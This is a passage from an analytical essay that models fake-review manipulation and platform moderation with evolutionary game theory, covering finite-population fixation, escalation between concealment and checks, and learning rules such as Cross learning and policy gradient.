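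In their model, offenders have to infer from past convictions whether a regulator is inspecting. Starting an inspection programme costs the regulator extra, for instance for new staff and research. If checking in the marketplace had a start-up cost of 0.6, then in the one-round equilibrium 25% of sellers would manipulate if the platform was known to have been checking already, and 40% if it was known to have been idle.

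Over many rounds, this difference produces what Dilmé and Garrett call reputation cycles, which disappear without start-up costs. After a conviction, firms believe the regulator is active and offend less. The regulator remains willing to inspect despite the lower offence rate, because stopping would mean paying the start-up cost again later. As time passes without a conviction, firms come to doubt that the regulator is still inspecting, and offences return to their earlier level.

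Several field studies that Dilmé and Garrett cite fit this pattern. Bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions, and paper mills polluted less after regulators fined other mills nearby. Drink-driving stayed lower for a while after police crackdowns ended. These observations show that an observed cycle need not come from imitation on both sides. In Dilmé and Garrett's model the regulator is fully forward-looking, and offending still rises and falls. The observations do not prove that the real regulators planned ahead, since short-sighted offenders who react late to a fall in enforcement would behave in much the same way.

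### The assumptions side by side

The rates in the table apply to small disturbances in the reference example. A negative rate means swings shrink. The last column gives the level of manipulation at the fixed point before and after p doubles from 10 to 20, or the long-run level where the defender commits.

| Assumption | Rate per unit of time | Interior fixed point | Manipulation at p = 10 and p = 20 |
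|---|---|---|---|
| Basic equations | 0 | centre | 25%, 25% |
| Check cost rises with checking, k = 1 + y | −0.125 | attracts | 37.5%, 31% |
| Fakes lose value as they spread, b = 5.25 − x | −0.094 | attracts | 25%, 25% |
| Attack tools get cheaper, a = 1.25 − x | +0.094 | repels | 25%, 25% |
| Random switching, m = 0.05 | −0.13 | attracts | 25%, 22% |
| Logit noise on both sides, T = 0.5 | −0.5 | attracts | 28%, 15% |
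| Other powers of the payoff difference in imitation | none | closed cycles | 25%, 25% |
| Direct switching without imitation | fades near the point | attracts | 25%, 25% |
| Division by average payoff | fades near the point | attracts, very slowly | 25%, 25% |
| Moderators react 0.1 late | +0.075 | repels | 25%, 25% |
| Immediate best reply, marginal cost 1 + y | −7.5 | attracts without oscillation | 37.5%, 31% |
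| Commitment to checking slightly above y* | depends on the margin | no longer a resting point | near 0%, near 0% |

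## Finite populations: how chance ends the cycle

If the last manipulator in a marketplace with a finite number of sellers turns honest, and sellers learn only by imitation, nobody is left to copy and manipulation never comes back. A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over a finite population entirely. Once this has happened in both populations, the system is in an absorbing state, which it cannot leave. The inspection game has four absorbing states, its four corners.

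### From one cycle to the next

At the interior fixed point of the reference example, as many sellers take up manipulation as give it up on average. In a marketplace with N sellers, about 0.9N switches occur per unit of time. With 100 sellers, that is 90 switches, and the numbers in the two directions typically differ by about √90, or 9.5, so chance alone moves the manipulation rate by nine or ten percentage points. With 10,000 sellers, it moves the rate by about one point.

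The system then follows the cycle it has landed on, and the next random move starts from there. Some moves shrink the cycle, but on average they widen it. If both populations have N members, the square of the swing in manipulation around 25% grows by about 1.5/N per unit of time. Manipulation could disappear once the swing reaches 25 percentage points.

| Size of each population | Random change in x per unit of time | Time until a typical swing reaches 25 points |
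|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 points | 4 units, less than one cycle |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 42 units, about 8 cycles |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 420 units, about 80 cycles |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 4,200 units, about 800 cycles |

The last column is only a guide to the order of magnitude. It applies a formula for small swings to large ones, but wide cycles bend away from the edges, so extinction takes somewhat longer than the column shows.

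The time grows in proportion to N because the noise term shrinks as 1/N, which *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* derives for a single population. But Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size when the mixed point is attracting. Random fluctuations must then move the system to the edge against a force that pulls it back.

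The outward drift also depends on how individuals copy one another. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) finds that, in a cyclic game like this one, the drift occurs at every finite population size if individuals compare themselves with one peer. If they reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to the population average, the drift turns inwards above a critical population size. According to Traulsen and colleagues, no mixed population can persist below that size.

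With 1,000 sellers and 1,000 moderators, manipulation is the most likely of the four behaviours to disappear first. In the reference example, on a cycle where manipulation falls to 0.1%, honesty never falls below 10% and checking stays between 8% and 92%. Once manipulation disappears, the moderators find nothing and stop checking, and the marketplace then stays without manipulation or checking.

### Liars and believers

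Vieira and Fontanari (2025) simulate this process for a game of deception in *When Less is More*. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies. A receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by ending up with the correct result, and otherwise the sender wins. The sender does better by lying to a receiver who believes the report and by telling the truth to one who doesn't, so the incentives cycle as in the inspection game.

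Each step of the simulation works as follows:

1. The program draws a focal sender and a focal receiver at random, and they play one round.
2. It draws a second sender and a second receiver, the models, who also play one round.
3. If the model sender earned more than the focal sender, the focal sender copies the model's strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest payoff difference in the game. The focal receiver does the same with the model receiver.

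The program repeats these steps until all senders use one strategy and all receivers use one strategy. Vieira and Fontanari ran it 100,000 times for each setting, with 100 to 800 players in each role. They also solved the exact probability equations for populations of 50, and the results matched the simulation.

Runs with 1,000 players per role follow the replicator equation closely for about one cycle and then drift to a corner. The average time to fixation is proportional to population size.

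Who wins depends on each role's stake, which is the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing. Because the copying probability is proportional to the payoff difference, the role with the higher stake adapts faster, and Vieira and Fontanari find that this role usually loses, whether it is the sender or the receiver. With equal stakes, a quarter of the runs that start from an even split end at each of the four corners.

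Adapting faster is a disadvantage here because the faster role is more likely to lose one of its strategies by chance. In a small cycle, a role that adapts twice as fast as its opponent swings about 1.4 times as widely, which brings it closer to the edges, where one of its strategies is rare. Suppose the last liar disappears while some receivers still believe and others don't. Believers now win every round, and disbelievers copy them. The receivers keep winning permanently because, although senders would do better by lying again, they have no liar left to imitate.

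Vieira and Fontanari conclude that the slower role is certain to win in the limit of infinite population size. Convergence to this limit is slow because the transition at equal stakes sharpens only with the fifth root of population size. Making the transition twice as sharp takes 32 times as many players, so a slightly slower role has only a modest advantage in populations of a few hundred.

They also find that a rare strategy can benefit from its rarity. If only 10% of receivers believe at the start and senders adapt much faster than receivers, belief is more likely than disbelief to take over. When most receivers disbelieve, senders do better by telling the truth, so truth-telling spreads quickly among them, and receivers then do better by believing. This effect fades in larger populations, because the system passes through many mixtures of strategies before it stops changing.

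### Crime and inspection

Ishikawa and Fontanari apply the same simulation to the inspection game, mostly with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. An inspection costs 1 and always detects a crime if there is one, and catching a criminal earns 4. At the start, half of the citizens are criminals and half of the inspectors inspect. They measure the share of 100,000 runs in which crime dies out.

For a fixed gain from crime, this share is close to one at very high penalties and at penalties barely above the gain. At penalties between these, crime is likely to take over. Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that finite populations resolve the penalty paradox and that policy should aim for one of the two extremes.

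The high-penalty result follows from how low crime falls during the cycle. With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 100, the replicator equations predict that crime will fall to 0.04% in its first trough. In a population of 1,000 citizens, that is less than one person, so crime disappears before inspectors relax enough for it to recover.

When the penalty for a crime is barely larger than the gain, nearly all inspectors have to inspect before crime brings a net loss. The cycle therefore stays close to full inspection, where chance easily removes the last inspector who doesn't inspect. After that, criminals lose slightly more than they gain, and crime slowly dies out.

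This second result is fragile, because a government that followed the advice to choose a light penalty would set it close to the threshold at which deterrence fails. With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 5.1, crime under full inspection shrinks at a rate of only 0.1, so it takes about 58 units of time to fall from 25% of citizens to one in a thousand. During that time inspections cost more than they bring in, and if a single inspector stopped inspecting, others would soon do the same. Underestimating the gain would be worse. If the penalty is below the gain, at 4.9 for example, crime is profitable even under full inspection and takes over.

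### How much of the penalty effect comes from the scaling

A copying probability cannot exceed one, so the simulation divides every payoff difference by the largest difference possible in the game. When the penalty is high, this divisor is the penalty minus the gain, which is what a caught criminal would have saved by obeying the law. Ishikawa and Fontanari attribute the high-penalty result to this scaling. The large divisor makes inspectors very slow to change strategy, which gives citizens time to settle on obeying the law.

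The size of the divisor cannot be the reason, because a larger divisor slows citizens as well. Doubling it halves all copying probabilities, so each run takes about twice as long, but the chances of the four outcomes stay practically the same. Ishikawa and Fontanari note that the divisor does not affect the shape of the cycles.

It matters that citizens and inspectors share one divisor. In the example above, a caught criminal's gap is 95, while an inspector's largest gap is 3. With a common divisor, a higher penalty makes citizens react more strongly relative to inspectors. This also explains why the ratio of gain to penalty does not determine the outcome in the simulations. A penalty of 10 does not reliably suppress crime even if the gain is small, because citizens have too little at stake to react faster than the inspectors.

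If each population instead divides by its own largest gap, as if people judged a loss by what is usual in their own role, the penalty of 100 no longer speeds citizens up. By the same cycle calculation, crime falls only to about 6.5%, or 65 criminals. Inspectors stop inspecting faster than crime recovers, and the share who inspect falls far below 1%. Inspection then probably disappears and crime takes over, the opposite of the published result.

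The penalty effect therefore depends on assuming that a loss of 95 moves a citizen about thirty times as strongly as a gain of 3 moves an inspector. That may be reasonable if both payoffs are in the same currency and both sides respond to it in the same way. It is less convincing if citizens face prison sentences and inspectors earn performance bonuses. Supporting the assumption requires evidence on how quickly each side changes its behaviour, which is not in the payoff table.

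### Very few inspectors

Ishikawa and Fontanari find that when there are very few inspectors, the outcome depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below the inspectors' break-even rate k/r, here 25%. The gain and the penalty don't matter. If crime starts at 50%, inspecting is profitable, so all inspectors quickly take it up and crime dies out. If it starts at 10%, inspecting loses money, so all inspectors stop and crime spreads to the whole population.

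As in the deception result, the fast role (inspectors) settles first and the slow role (citizens) adapts to it. But inspectors are faster only because one inspector and one citizen reconsider at each step, and there are fewer inspectors. With 1,000 citizens and ten inspectors, each inspector reconsiders a hundred times as often as each citizen.

If everyone reconsidered equally often, a group of ten inspectors would be noisier but would not adapt faster. The crime rate could cross 25% before they had settled, and its initial level would predict the outcome much less reliably. The result therefore applies to enforcers who adapt much faster than the public. A small agency might adapt quickly because it has few people to persuade, or slowly because its budget is set once a year.

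### When a lost behaviour can return

All of these results assume that a lost strategy never returns. Random switching, which damps the cycles in large populations, can bring it back, so the final states become temporary.

Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, work out what happens when random switches are very rare. The populations stay at a corner until one individual switches behaviour. The new behaviour then either disappears or takes over before the next random switch, leaving the system at the same corner or a neighbouring one. Since the other population stays uniform in the meantime, the new behaviour's advantage stays constant as it spreads, so the probability of a takeover is easy to calculate.

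Applied to the marketplace, with large populations of equal size, the method gives the following results.

| Corner | Behaviour that can invade | Chance that one newcomer takes over | Share of time spent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, no checking | manipulation | 100% | 23% |
| All manipulate, nobody checks | checking | 94% | 25% |
| All manipulate, all check | honesty | 83% | 28% |
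| No manipulation, all check | not checking | 100% | 23% |

The marketplace cycles through the corners in this order. Manipulation averages 53%, more than twice the 25% under the replicator equation, because the time spent at each corner now depends mainly on how long it takes somebody to try something new. Doubling the loss p from 10 to 20 lowers this average only to 52%. The penalty paradox reappears, and the divisor does not contribute to it because the divisor cancels out of the takeover probabilities.

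Rare switching also reverses the finding about speed. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) studies a game with the same circular incentives as the one between liars and believers. It finds that the faster-evolving population does better in the long run, whether its speed comes from shorter generations, more frequent mutation, stronger selection or larger size. A large population that produces new variants twice as often as an otherwise identical opponent spends two thirds of the time in states that favour it.

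The two findings are consistent because random switching lets a role escape after it gets stuck. Without switching, the faster role gets stuck first, so the slower role makes the last move, which alone decides the outcome. With switching, the faster role still gets stuck first but escapes sooner, while a slower role that falls behind stays behind for a long time.

Suppose moderators in the marketplace try the other behaviour ten times as often as sellers do. Manipulation stays at about 54%, but moderators now check nearly all of it, and undetected fakes fall from 31% of encounters to 14%. A platform that chose to adapt slowly because of the deception result would miss this gain.

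The system spends most of its time at corners only if random switching is very rare. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites a threshold of 1/(N ln N) per update, derived for a single population. That is about one random switch in 7,000 updates for 1,000 people, and one in 460 for 100 people. Sellers probably experiment more often than that.

With more frequent random switching, damping limits the swings that chance produces. If every seller and every moderator switches at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time, the swings grow until damping balances chance, typically at about 8 percentage points in populations of 1,000. Manipulation then fluctuates irregularly around 25% and is unlikely to disappear. In populations of 100, the swings reach about 24 points, enough to eliminate manipulation from time to time, but it soon returns because sellers make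 about five random switches per unit of time.

### When a population is small enough

Vieira and Fontanari consider eventual fixation more relevant than the cycles of the replicator equation because real populations are finite. But its relevance depends on how long fixation takes. If a unit of time is a month, it takes a few months for chance to put manipulation at risk of dying out in populations of 100, and at least three and a half years in populations of 1,000. In populations of 100,000 it takes about 350 years, and the payoffs will have changed greatly by then. In a large marketplace, a reporting delay or a little noise in people's choices affects the cycle much more than chance does.

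However, the smaller population can determine how soon chance ends the cycle. With 100,000 sellers and thirty moderators who reconsider as often as the sellers do, randomness among the moderators alone widens the cycle so much that one of the behaviours could disappear within a few cycles. If checking disappears, manipulation can spread from a handful of sellers to nearly all of them in about three units of time.

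A population's smallest size also matters more than its average size. *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen* (Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues, 2013) models hosts and parasites whose numbers rise and fall with each side's success. Together with chance, these fluctuations quickly eliminate genetic variants, and the cycles collapse. Something similar could happen in a marketplace where sellers leave after a bad season or the platform dismisses moderators when they find little, because the few who remain are more likely to all be of one kind.

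Staff turnover can instead bring checking back after every current member of a department has dropped it. This happens, for example, when a department of thirty replaces a few people each year and some of the new hires are used to checking. It does not happen if new staff are trained only by watching their colleagues.

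## New tactics: escalation beyond a fixed list of strategies

Random switching and staff turnover can bring back a behaviour that has died out, but only one on the model's list. New tactics have to come from outside the replicator equation, whether a seller invents them or a neural network produces them in training.

### Cycling and escalation

People use "arms race" to mean either cycling, in which known tactics become more and less common in turn, or escalation, in which better tactics replace existing ones. The replicator equation shows only cycling unless the modeller adds strategies.

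Biologists draw the same distinction. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen proposed that species have to keep evolving to survive because their enemies evolve too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) divides such contests into three kinds. In the fluctuating kind, parasites specialise on common host types, which gives rare types an advantage, and the frequencies of host and parasite types oscillate. In the escalatory kind, each side gains by exceeding the other on a single scale, such as a newt's toxin against a snake's resistance to it. In the chase kind, the victim can escape in many directions and the exploiter follows.

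*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* recommends testing each side against opponents from several past dates, because a single snapshot cannot show whether the contest is escalating or fluctuating. If it is escalating, infectivity and resistance increase steadily over time, whereas if it is fluctuating, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against older ones. For example, viruses that infect bacteria on horse chestnut leaves were good at infecting bacteria from the recent past but less good at infecting those from four months earlier. A review platform could run the same test by planting copies of old fake reviews among current ones. If moderators catch last month's fakes but miss those from two years ago, their checks have changed without improving overall.

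### An invasion sequence in the marketplace

Suppose a seller in the reference example finds a way to hide fake reviews, for instance by posting them from old accounts with a normal history. Hiding costs 1 more in effort, and an ordinary check catches a hidden fake with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. At a checking rate y, the sellers' payoffs are:

- honesty: 0
- open manipulation: 5 − 1 − 0.8 × 10y = 4 − 8y
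- hidden manipulation: 5 − 2 − 0.4 × 10y = 3 − 4y

Hidden manipulation does better than open manipulation when the checking rate y is above 0.25, and better than honesty when y is below 0.75. At the interior fixed point (0.25, 0.5), it earns 1 while the other two strategies earn 0, so a few hidden manipulators multiply at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. If the populations are cycling, they still multiply at this rate on average, because the checking rate averages 0.5 over a cycle.

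Checking a hidden manipulator earns a moderator only 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1, compared with 3 for checking an open one. Once hidden manipulation has replaced the open kind, moderators break even when half of the sellers manipulate, and sellers break even when three quarters of the moderators check, so the interior fixed point moves to (0.5, 0.75). Open manipulation would lose 2 there, so it does not come back.

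Hiding benefits the sellers only during the transition. At the new fixed point they again earn zero on average, and each manipulation takes twice the effort. The platform is permanently worse off. If each undetected fake does harm of 5, the platform's loss per encounter, including the cost of checks, doubles from 1.25 to 2.5.

Suppose a moderator develops an advanced check that costs 1.5 and catches both kinds of manipulation with probability 0.8. When half the sellers are hiding fakes, it earns 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, while an ordinary check earns nothing. The advanced check replaces the ordinary one, and the fixed point moves to (0.375, 0.375).

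Hiding is then wasted effort, because the advanced check catches both kinds equally often. Open manipulation earns 4 − 8 × 0.375 = 1 and returns. Once it has displaced hidden manipulation, the advanced check finds nothing that the ordinary check would miss. The ordinary check earns 4 × 0.375 − 1 = 0.5 and also returns, which restores the original situation.

| Tactics in use | Manipulation rate | Checking rate | Undetected fakes per encounter | Tactic that can invade | Its payoff |
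|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open manipulation, ordinary check | 25% | 50% | 15% | hidden manipulation | 1 |
| hidden manipulation, ordinary check | 50% | 75% | 35% | advanced check | 0.5 |
| hidden manipulation, advanced check | 37.5% | 37.5% | 26% | open manipulation | 1 |
| open manipulation, advanced check | 37.5% | 50% | 22.5% | ordinary check | 0.5 |

These steps give only the order of invasions, not their timing, and they assume that each newcomer fully displaces its rival before the next one spreads. In practice the stages would overlap. All the behaviours can coexist at a fixed point where 62.5% of sellers are honest, 12.5% manipulate openly and 25% hide their fakes, while half of the moderators do not check and a quarter use each of the two kinds of check. The enlarged game is still a rescaled zero-sum game, so under the replicator equation the populations would keep moving around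 this mixture without reaching it, and no tactic would die out in a large population.

Escalation has therefore turned into cycling among a longer list of tactics. The old tactics return because they are cheaper than the new ones. If the advanced check cost 0.9 instead of 1.5, it would beat the ordinary check against any mix of sellers and replace it permanently. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* describes the same condition in biology. If parasites suffer no disadvantage from infecting more kinds of host, and hosts suffer none from resisting more kinds of parasite, the ranges of infection and resistance both keep growing.

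### When costly deception does better

It seems obvious that deception should become rarer as its cost rises. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, describe a game in which the opposite can happen. Their players sit on a square grid, play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. In the milder version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1.3 while the victim loses 0.3. There are three strategies:

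- Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with probability q and then refuse to cooperate.
- Open defectors always defect and do not disguise it.
- Deceitful defectors pay a cost γ in every encounter to pass as cooperators, and the disguise always works.

If recognition is good enough, cooperators displace open defectors, open defectors displace deceivers because they avoid the cost of deception, γ, and deceivers displace cooperators. With perfect recognition, deceivers become more common as γ rises, until open defectors die out. Beyond that point, raising γ reduces deception, and cooperators take over completely when γ exceeds about 0.4.

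Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, attribute this result to the circular ranking. A higher cost slows the spread of deceivers among cooperators, and the additional cooperators displace open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. Supporting one strategy can likewise benefit another more. When cooperators in this game became more reluctant to copy others, deceivers benefited most, as long as all three strategies survived.

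Better recognition does not always help cooperators either. At a cost of 0.2, improving recognition beyond a certain point replaces open defectors with deceivers and leaves the share of cooperators almost unchanged. In a version with a stronger temptation to defect, cooperators can take over completely at an intermediate recognition probability but not at a higher one.

The replicator equation for a well-mixed population explains part of these results, although Szolnoki and Perc say that only the spatial patterns on the grid can explain them. At the equation's interior fixed point, open defectors and deceivers must have equal payoffs. Deception adds 1.3q times the share of cooperators to a deceiver's payoff and subtracts γ, so the share of cooperators must be γ/(1.3q), which falls as recognition improves. With perfect recognition, doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share of deceivers at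 this point from 26% to 51% and halves the share of open defectors from 67% to 33%. The grid matters for survival, because in a well-mixed population with perfect recognition the trace of the Jacobian at this point is positive and oscillations around it grow, whereas on the grid the three strategies persist in moving waves.

The result assumes that cooperators never see through the disguise and that all three strategies compete in one population. Neither assumption holds in the marketplace. Moderators catch some hidden fakes, and sellers and moderators are separate populations, so the sellers' shares at the fixed point depend only on the moderators' payoffs. Raising the extra cost of hiding from 1 to 1.5 therefore leaves hidden manipulation at 25% in the mixture of all the tactics, but lowers the share of moderators who use the advanced check from 25% to 12.5%.

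### Sophistication as an evolving trait

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model individuals who each have a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, with no highest level. Both traits evolve. When two individuals with different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other about its own preferences and intentions. If no deception occurs, each sees the other's preferences, and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game that these preferences define. Higher levels of sophistication reduce fitness more, and the reduction grows without limit.

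Their main result concerns games without exact ties between payoffs. In these games, a stable population always plays the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff, and everyone has the lowest level of sophistication. Whether such a population can exist depends on the "effective cost of deception", which is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. If the game also offers a way to punish cheats, the efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from cheating is no larger than the effective cost of deception.

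Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, and someone who cheats a cooperator earns 4, so the gain from cheating is 1. If the second level costs 0.6 and its deceptions work half of the time, its effective cost is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and cooperation is stable unless a higher level has an effective cost below 1. If the second level costs 0.4, its effective cost is 0.8. A few deceivers then earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.1 more than everyone else, and the population has no stable state.

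Heller and Mohlin conclude that in their model a cognitive arms race can occur only out of equilibrium or in games with ties. They identify resting states but do not follow the population over time, so their analysis cannot show whether a population without a stable state would escalate or cycle. They find a lasting mix of sophistication levels in rock-paper-scissors, where sophisticated players win more often but the burden of their sophistication cancels the gain. Similarly, hidden manipulators in the mixture described above escape checks more often than open manipulators but earn no more.

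### Tactics on a continuous scale

Adaptive dynamics describes tactics that change in small steps, such as how carefully a seller hides fake reviews. It starts with a population in which everyone has the same trait value and tests whether a rare mutant with a slightly different value would multiply there. The mutant's growth rate is its invasion fitness, and the slope of invasion fitness at the current trait value is the selection gradient. In the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, the trait changes in the direction of the gradient, and changes faster if mutations are larger or more frequent. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021) applies this method to how soon a predator and its prey each give up a stand-off.

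The replicator equation follows the shares of fixed tactics, whereas the canonical equation follows how a tactic changes as successful mutants keep replacing the residents. The tactic need not settle on a final value. *Evolutionary cycling in predator-prey interactions* (Dieckmann, Law and Marrow, 1995) shows this for predators and prey whose traits can be interpreted as body sizes. Each predator is most effective at hunting prey of a certain size relative to its own, and without predators the prey would evolve towards an intermediate size.

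They find three possible outcomes: both sizes settle at fixed values, the predator dies out, or both sizes keep changing in a repeating cycle. The cycle requires predators that are moderately efficient at turning the prey they catch into offspring. Inefficient predators put too little pressure on the prey to move it away from its preferred size, and very efficient ones can live well without following it. The prey must also evolve fast enough that the predators don't catch up.

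Unlike the closed cycles of the inspection game, the cycle in body sizes is a limit cycle, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance. *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution* (Dieckmann 1997), a thesis that reprints the paper, shows that random mutations make the timing of the cycles irregular, but a counteracting force pulls the sizes back when they leave the usual path.

Earlier theorists argued that perpetual coevolution needs traits that can become ever more extreme. Dieckmann and colleagues regard such traits as unrealistic for most purposes, and they show, using cycles, that coevolution can continue indefinitely without them. A steady stream of new tricks and checks on a platform is therefore not evidence that either side is getting better.

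*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports escalating arms races alongside strategy chases without escalation between digital predators and prey in experiments with the Avida software.

### The cost assumption that stops escalation

Suppose concealment in the marketplace comes in steps, each of which cuts detection power by a fifth and adds 0.4 to the effort of every manipulation. At the interior fixed point, a manipulator's expected loss from checks always equals the net benefit, which is 4 before anyone hides. The first step therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.8 and adds only 0.4 in effort, so it spreads.

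Each step also reduces the net benefit, and moderators adjust their checking until the expected loss matches it again. After five steps, the net benefit and expected loss have both fallen to 2. A sixth step would reduce each by another 0.4, so sellers would gain nothing from it and concealment stops there. By then, detection power has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.26, 76% of sellers manipulate, and 76% of moderators check.

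Better checks would not restart the escalation as long as neither side wins outright. They would lower the checking rate, but the expected loss would stay at 2, so the sixth step would still not be worthwhile.

Escalation in this example stops because each step lowers the payoff from every use by a further fixed amount, while the benefit of a manipulation is limited. Heller and Mohlin's assumption that the payoff lost to sophistication grows without limit has a similar effect, since at some level of sophistication the loss must exceed the most anyone can win.

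If each step cost half as much as the one before, starting from 0.4, the total cost would never exceed 0.8. The expected loss at the fixed point would stay above 3.2, so every further step would save at least 0.64 and be worth taking. Escalation could continue indefinitely if moderators kept improving their checks. Otherwise, detection power would eventually fall below 0.2, and moderators would stop checking because checks would no longer be worth their cost.

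If only the inventor pays the development costs, they do not stop escalation either. They may delay the next tactic, but once it exists, imitators pay only the cost of using it.

The corresponding limit for moderators is proportional. At the fixed point, a check brings in exactly what it costs, so a tool that catches 20% more fakes is worthwhile if it raises the cost of a check by less than 20%. When sellers hide their fakes, the advanced check catches twice as many as the ordinary one, so it spreads despite costing 50% more. When sellers do not hide them, it catches no more than the ordinary check and disappears.

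Experiments with bacteria and the viruses that infect them support the role of running costs. In one experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues review, resistance and infectivity escalated for a long time and then began to fluctuate, apparently because the accumulated costs of resistance made further escalation harder for the bacteria. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance costs more, resistance and infectivity in the same bacteria and viruses fluctuated from the start.

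A contest can also stop because one side runs out of new tactics. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities* reviews early laboratory studies in which coevolution ended after half to one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence, when the bacteria evolved resistance that the virus could not overcome.

For fake reviews, the running cost depends on the method. Buying old accounts costs money every time, so this kind of concealment should reach a limit. Software that writes more convincing text may cost almost nothing extra per review, in which case the sellers' costs alone will not stop the escalation.

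## Which learning rules follow the replicator equation

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes a second interpretation of the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population becomes the probability that one player chooses it. If a seller uses a learning program to decide when to post fake reviews, and the platform uses one to run its checks, each program takes the place of a population. The manipulation rate x is then the probability that the seller's program manipulates in the next encounter, and the checking rate y is the probability that the platform's program checks.

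Whether two programs behave like sellers and moderators depends on how they adjust x and y after each encounter. Several learning rules follow the replicator equation when the adjustments are small, but policy gradient, one of the most common methods in machine learning, does not.

### Learning from rewards alone

Under a rule John Cross proposed in 1973, an action that brings a reward becomes more likely, in proportion to the reward. If the seller's program manipulates and receives a reward r, x rises by αr(1 − x), where α is a small step size. If it stays honest and receives r, x falls by αrx.

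The rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Adding 6 to the seller's payoffs and dividing by 10 turns the 4 for an uncaught fake into 1, the −6 for a caught fake into 0, and the 0 for honesty into 0.6. With α = 0.1 and x = 0.5, an uncaught fake raises x to 0.55, an honest encounter lowers it to 0.47, and a caught fake leaves it unchanged.

The program manipulates with probability x and stays honest with probability 1 − x. If the average rewards are R₁ for manipulation and R₀ for honesty, the expected change in x is

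x · αR₁(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αR₀x = αx(1 − x)(R₁ − R₀).

In the reference example, R₁ − R₀ is (4 − 8y)/10, so on average x follows the attackers' equation at a speed of α/10. In a population, the factor x(1 − x) measured how often people with different behaviour meet. Here, x appears because the program can reinforce manipulation only when it manipulates, and 1 − x appears because a probability close to one has little room to rise.

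The platform's payoffs range from −1 to 4, so adding 1 and dividing by 5 converts them to rewards between 0 and 1. With the same α, its program moves at speed α/5, twice the speed of the seller's. This difference in speed changes the path but not the fixed points, as it does when populations compare payoffs at different intervals.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, prove that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. Bloembergen and colleagues simulate two Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games, including matching pennies, and find that the learners closely follow the equation's paths.

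At that step size, chance in single encounters would still move x by about three percentage points per unit of time near the marketplace's interior fixed point, as much as in a population of 1,000 sellers. The programs should therefore complete several cycles before chance drives them towards a corner. A smaller α reduces the noise but slows learning in the same proportion.

The result also depends on how the rule treats losses. In a working paper with the same title, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for the replicator limit. They find that when those conditions fail, a second effect appears, called "probability matching", in which the learner chooses actions in proportion to how often they succeed instead of settling on the better one.

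A small change to Cross's rule has a similar effect. If the programs no longer shift their payoffs to make them positive, and a loss makes the chosen action less likely, then a loss of ℓ after a manipulation lowers x by αℓx. This adds a term to the replicator equation, (1 − 2x) times the average loss, which pulls x towards one half much as random switching does. When both programs learn this way in the same game, they stop cycling and settle at about 39% manipulation and 64% checking.

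### Learning from every payoff

Cross's rule uses only the payoff of the action the program chose, while multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, uses the payoffs of all actions. After each round, Hedge multiplies each action's weight by exp(h × the action's payoff), where h is the step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one.

With two actions, the odds of manipulating, x/(1 − x), grow by a factor of e^(h(4 − 8y)). At x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, a step of 0.1 raises the odds from 1 to about 1.27 and x from 0.5 to 0.56. In terms of the log-odds u, the update is simply

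u(new) = u(old) + h(4 − 8y).

As h approaches zero, this becomes du/dt = 4 − 8y, which is the replicator equation written in log-odds. The platform's program also follows the replicator equation in this limit, with the log-odds of checking as its variable.

Multiplicative weights avoids the noise of Cross's rule, but a seller's program would need the payoff that a fake review would have earned each time the program stayed honest. It could estimate that payoff from the checking rate y, if it can observe y.

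### Policy gradient and its extra factor

A policy is a learner's rule for choosing actions. Policy gradient adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. The marketplace needs only one parameter, θ, which is again the log-odds of manipulating. The sigmoid function converts θ to x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The program's expected payoff is x(4 − 8y). When θ increases slightly, x increases by x(1 − x) times as much, so the slope of the expected payoff is x(1 − x)(4 − 8y), and policy gradient sets

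dθ/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 8y).

Converting the change in θ back into a change in x brings in the factor x(1 − x) a second time:

**dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(4 − 8y)**

If the platform learns in the same way, dy/dt = y²(1 − y)²(4x − 1). At x = 0.01 the extra factor x(1 − x) is 0.0099, so x changes about 100 times more slowly than under the replicator equation.

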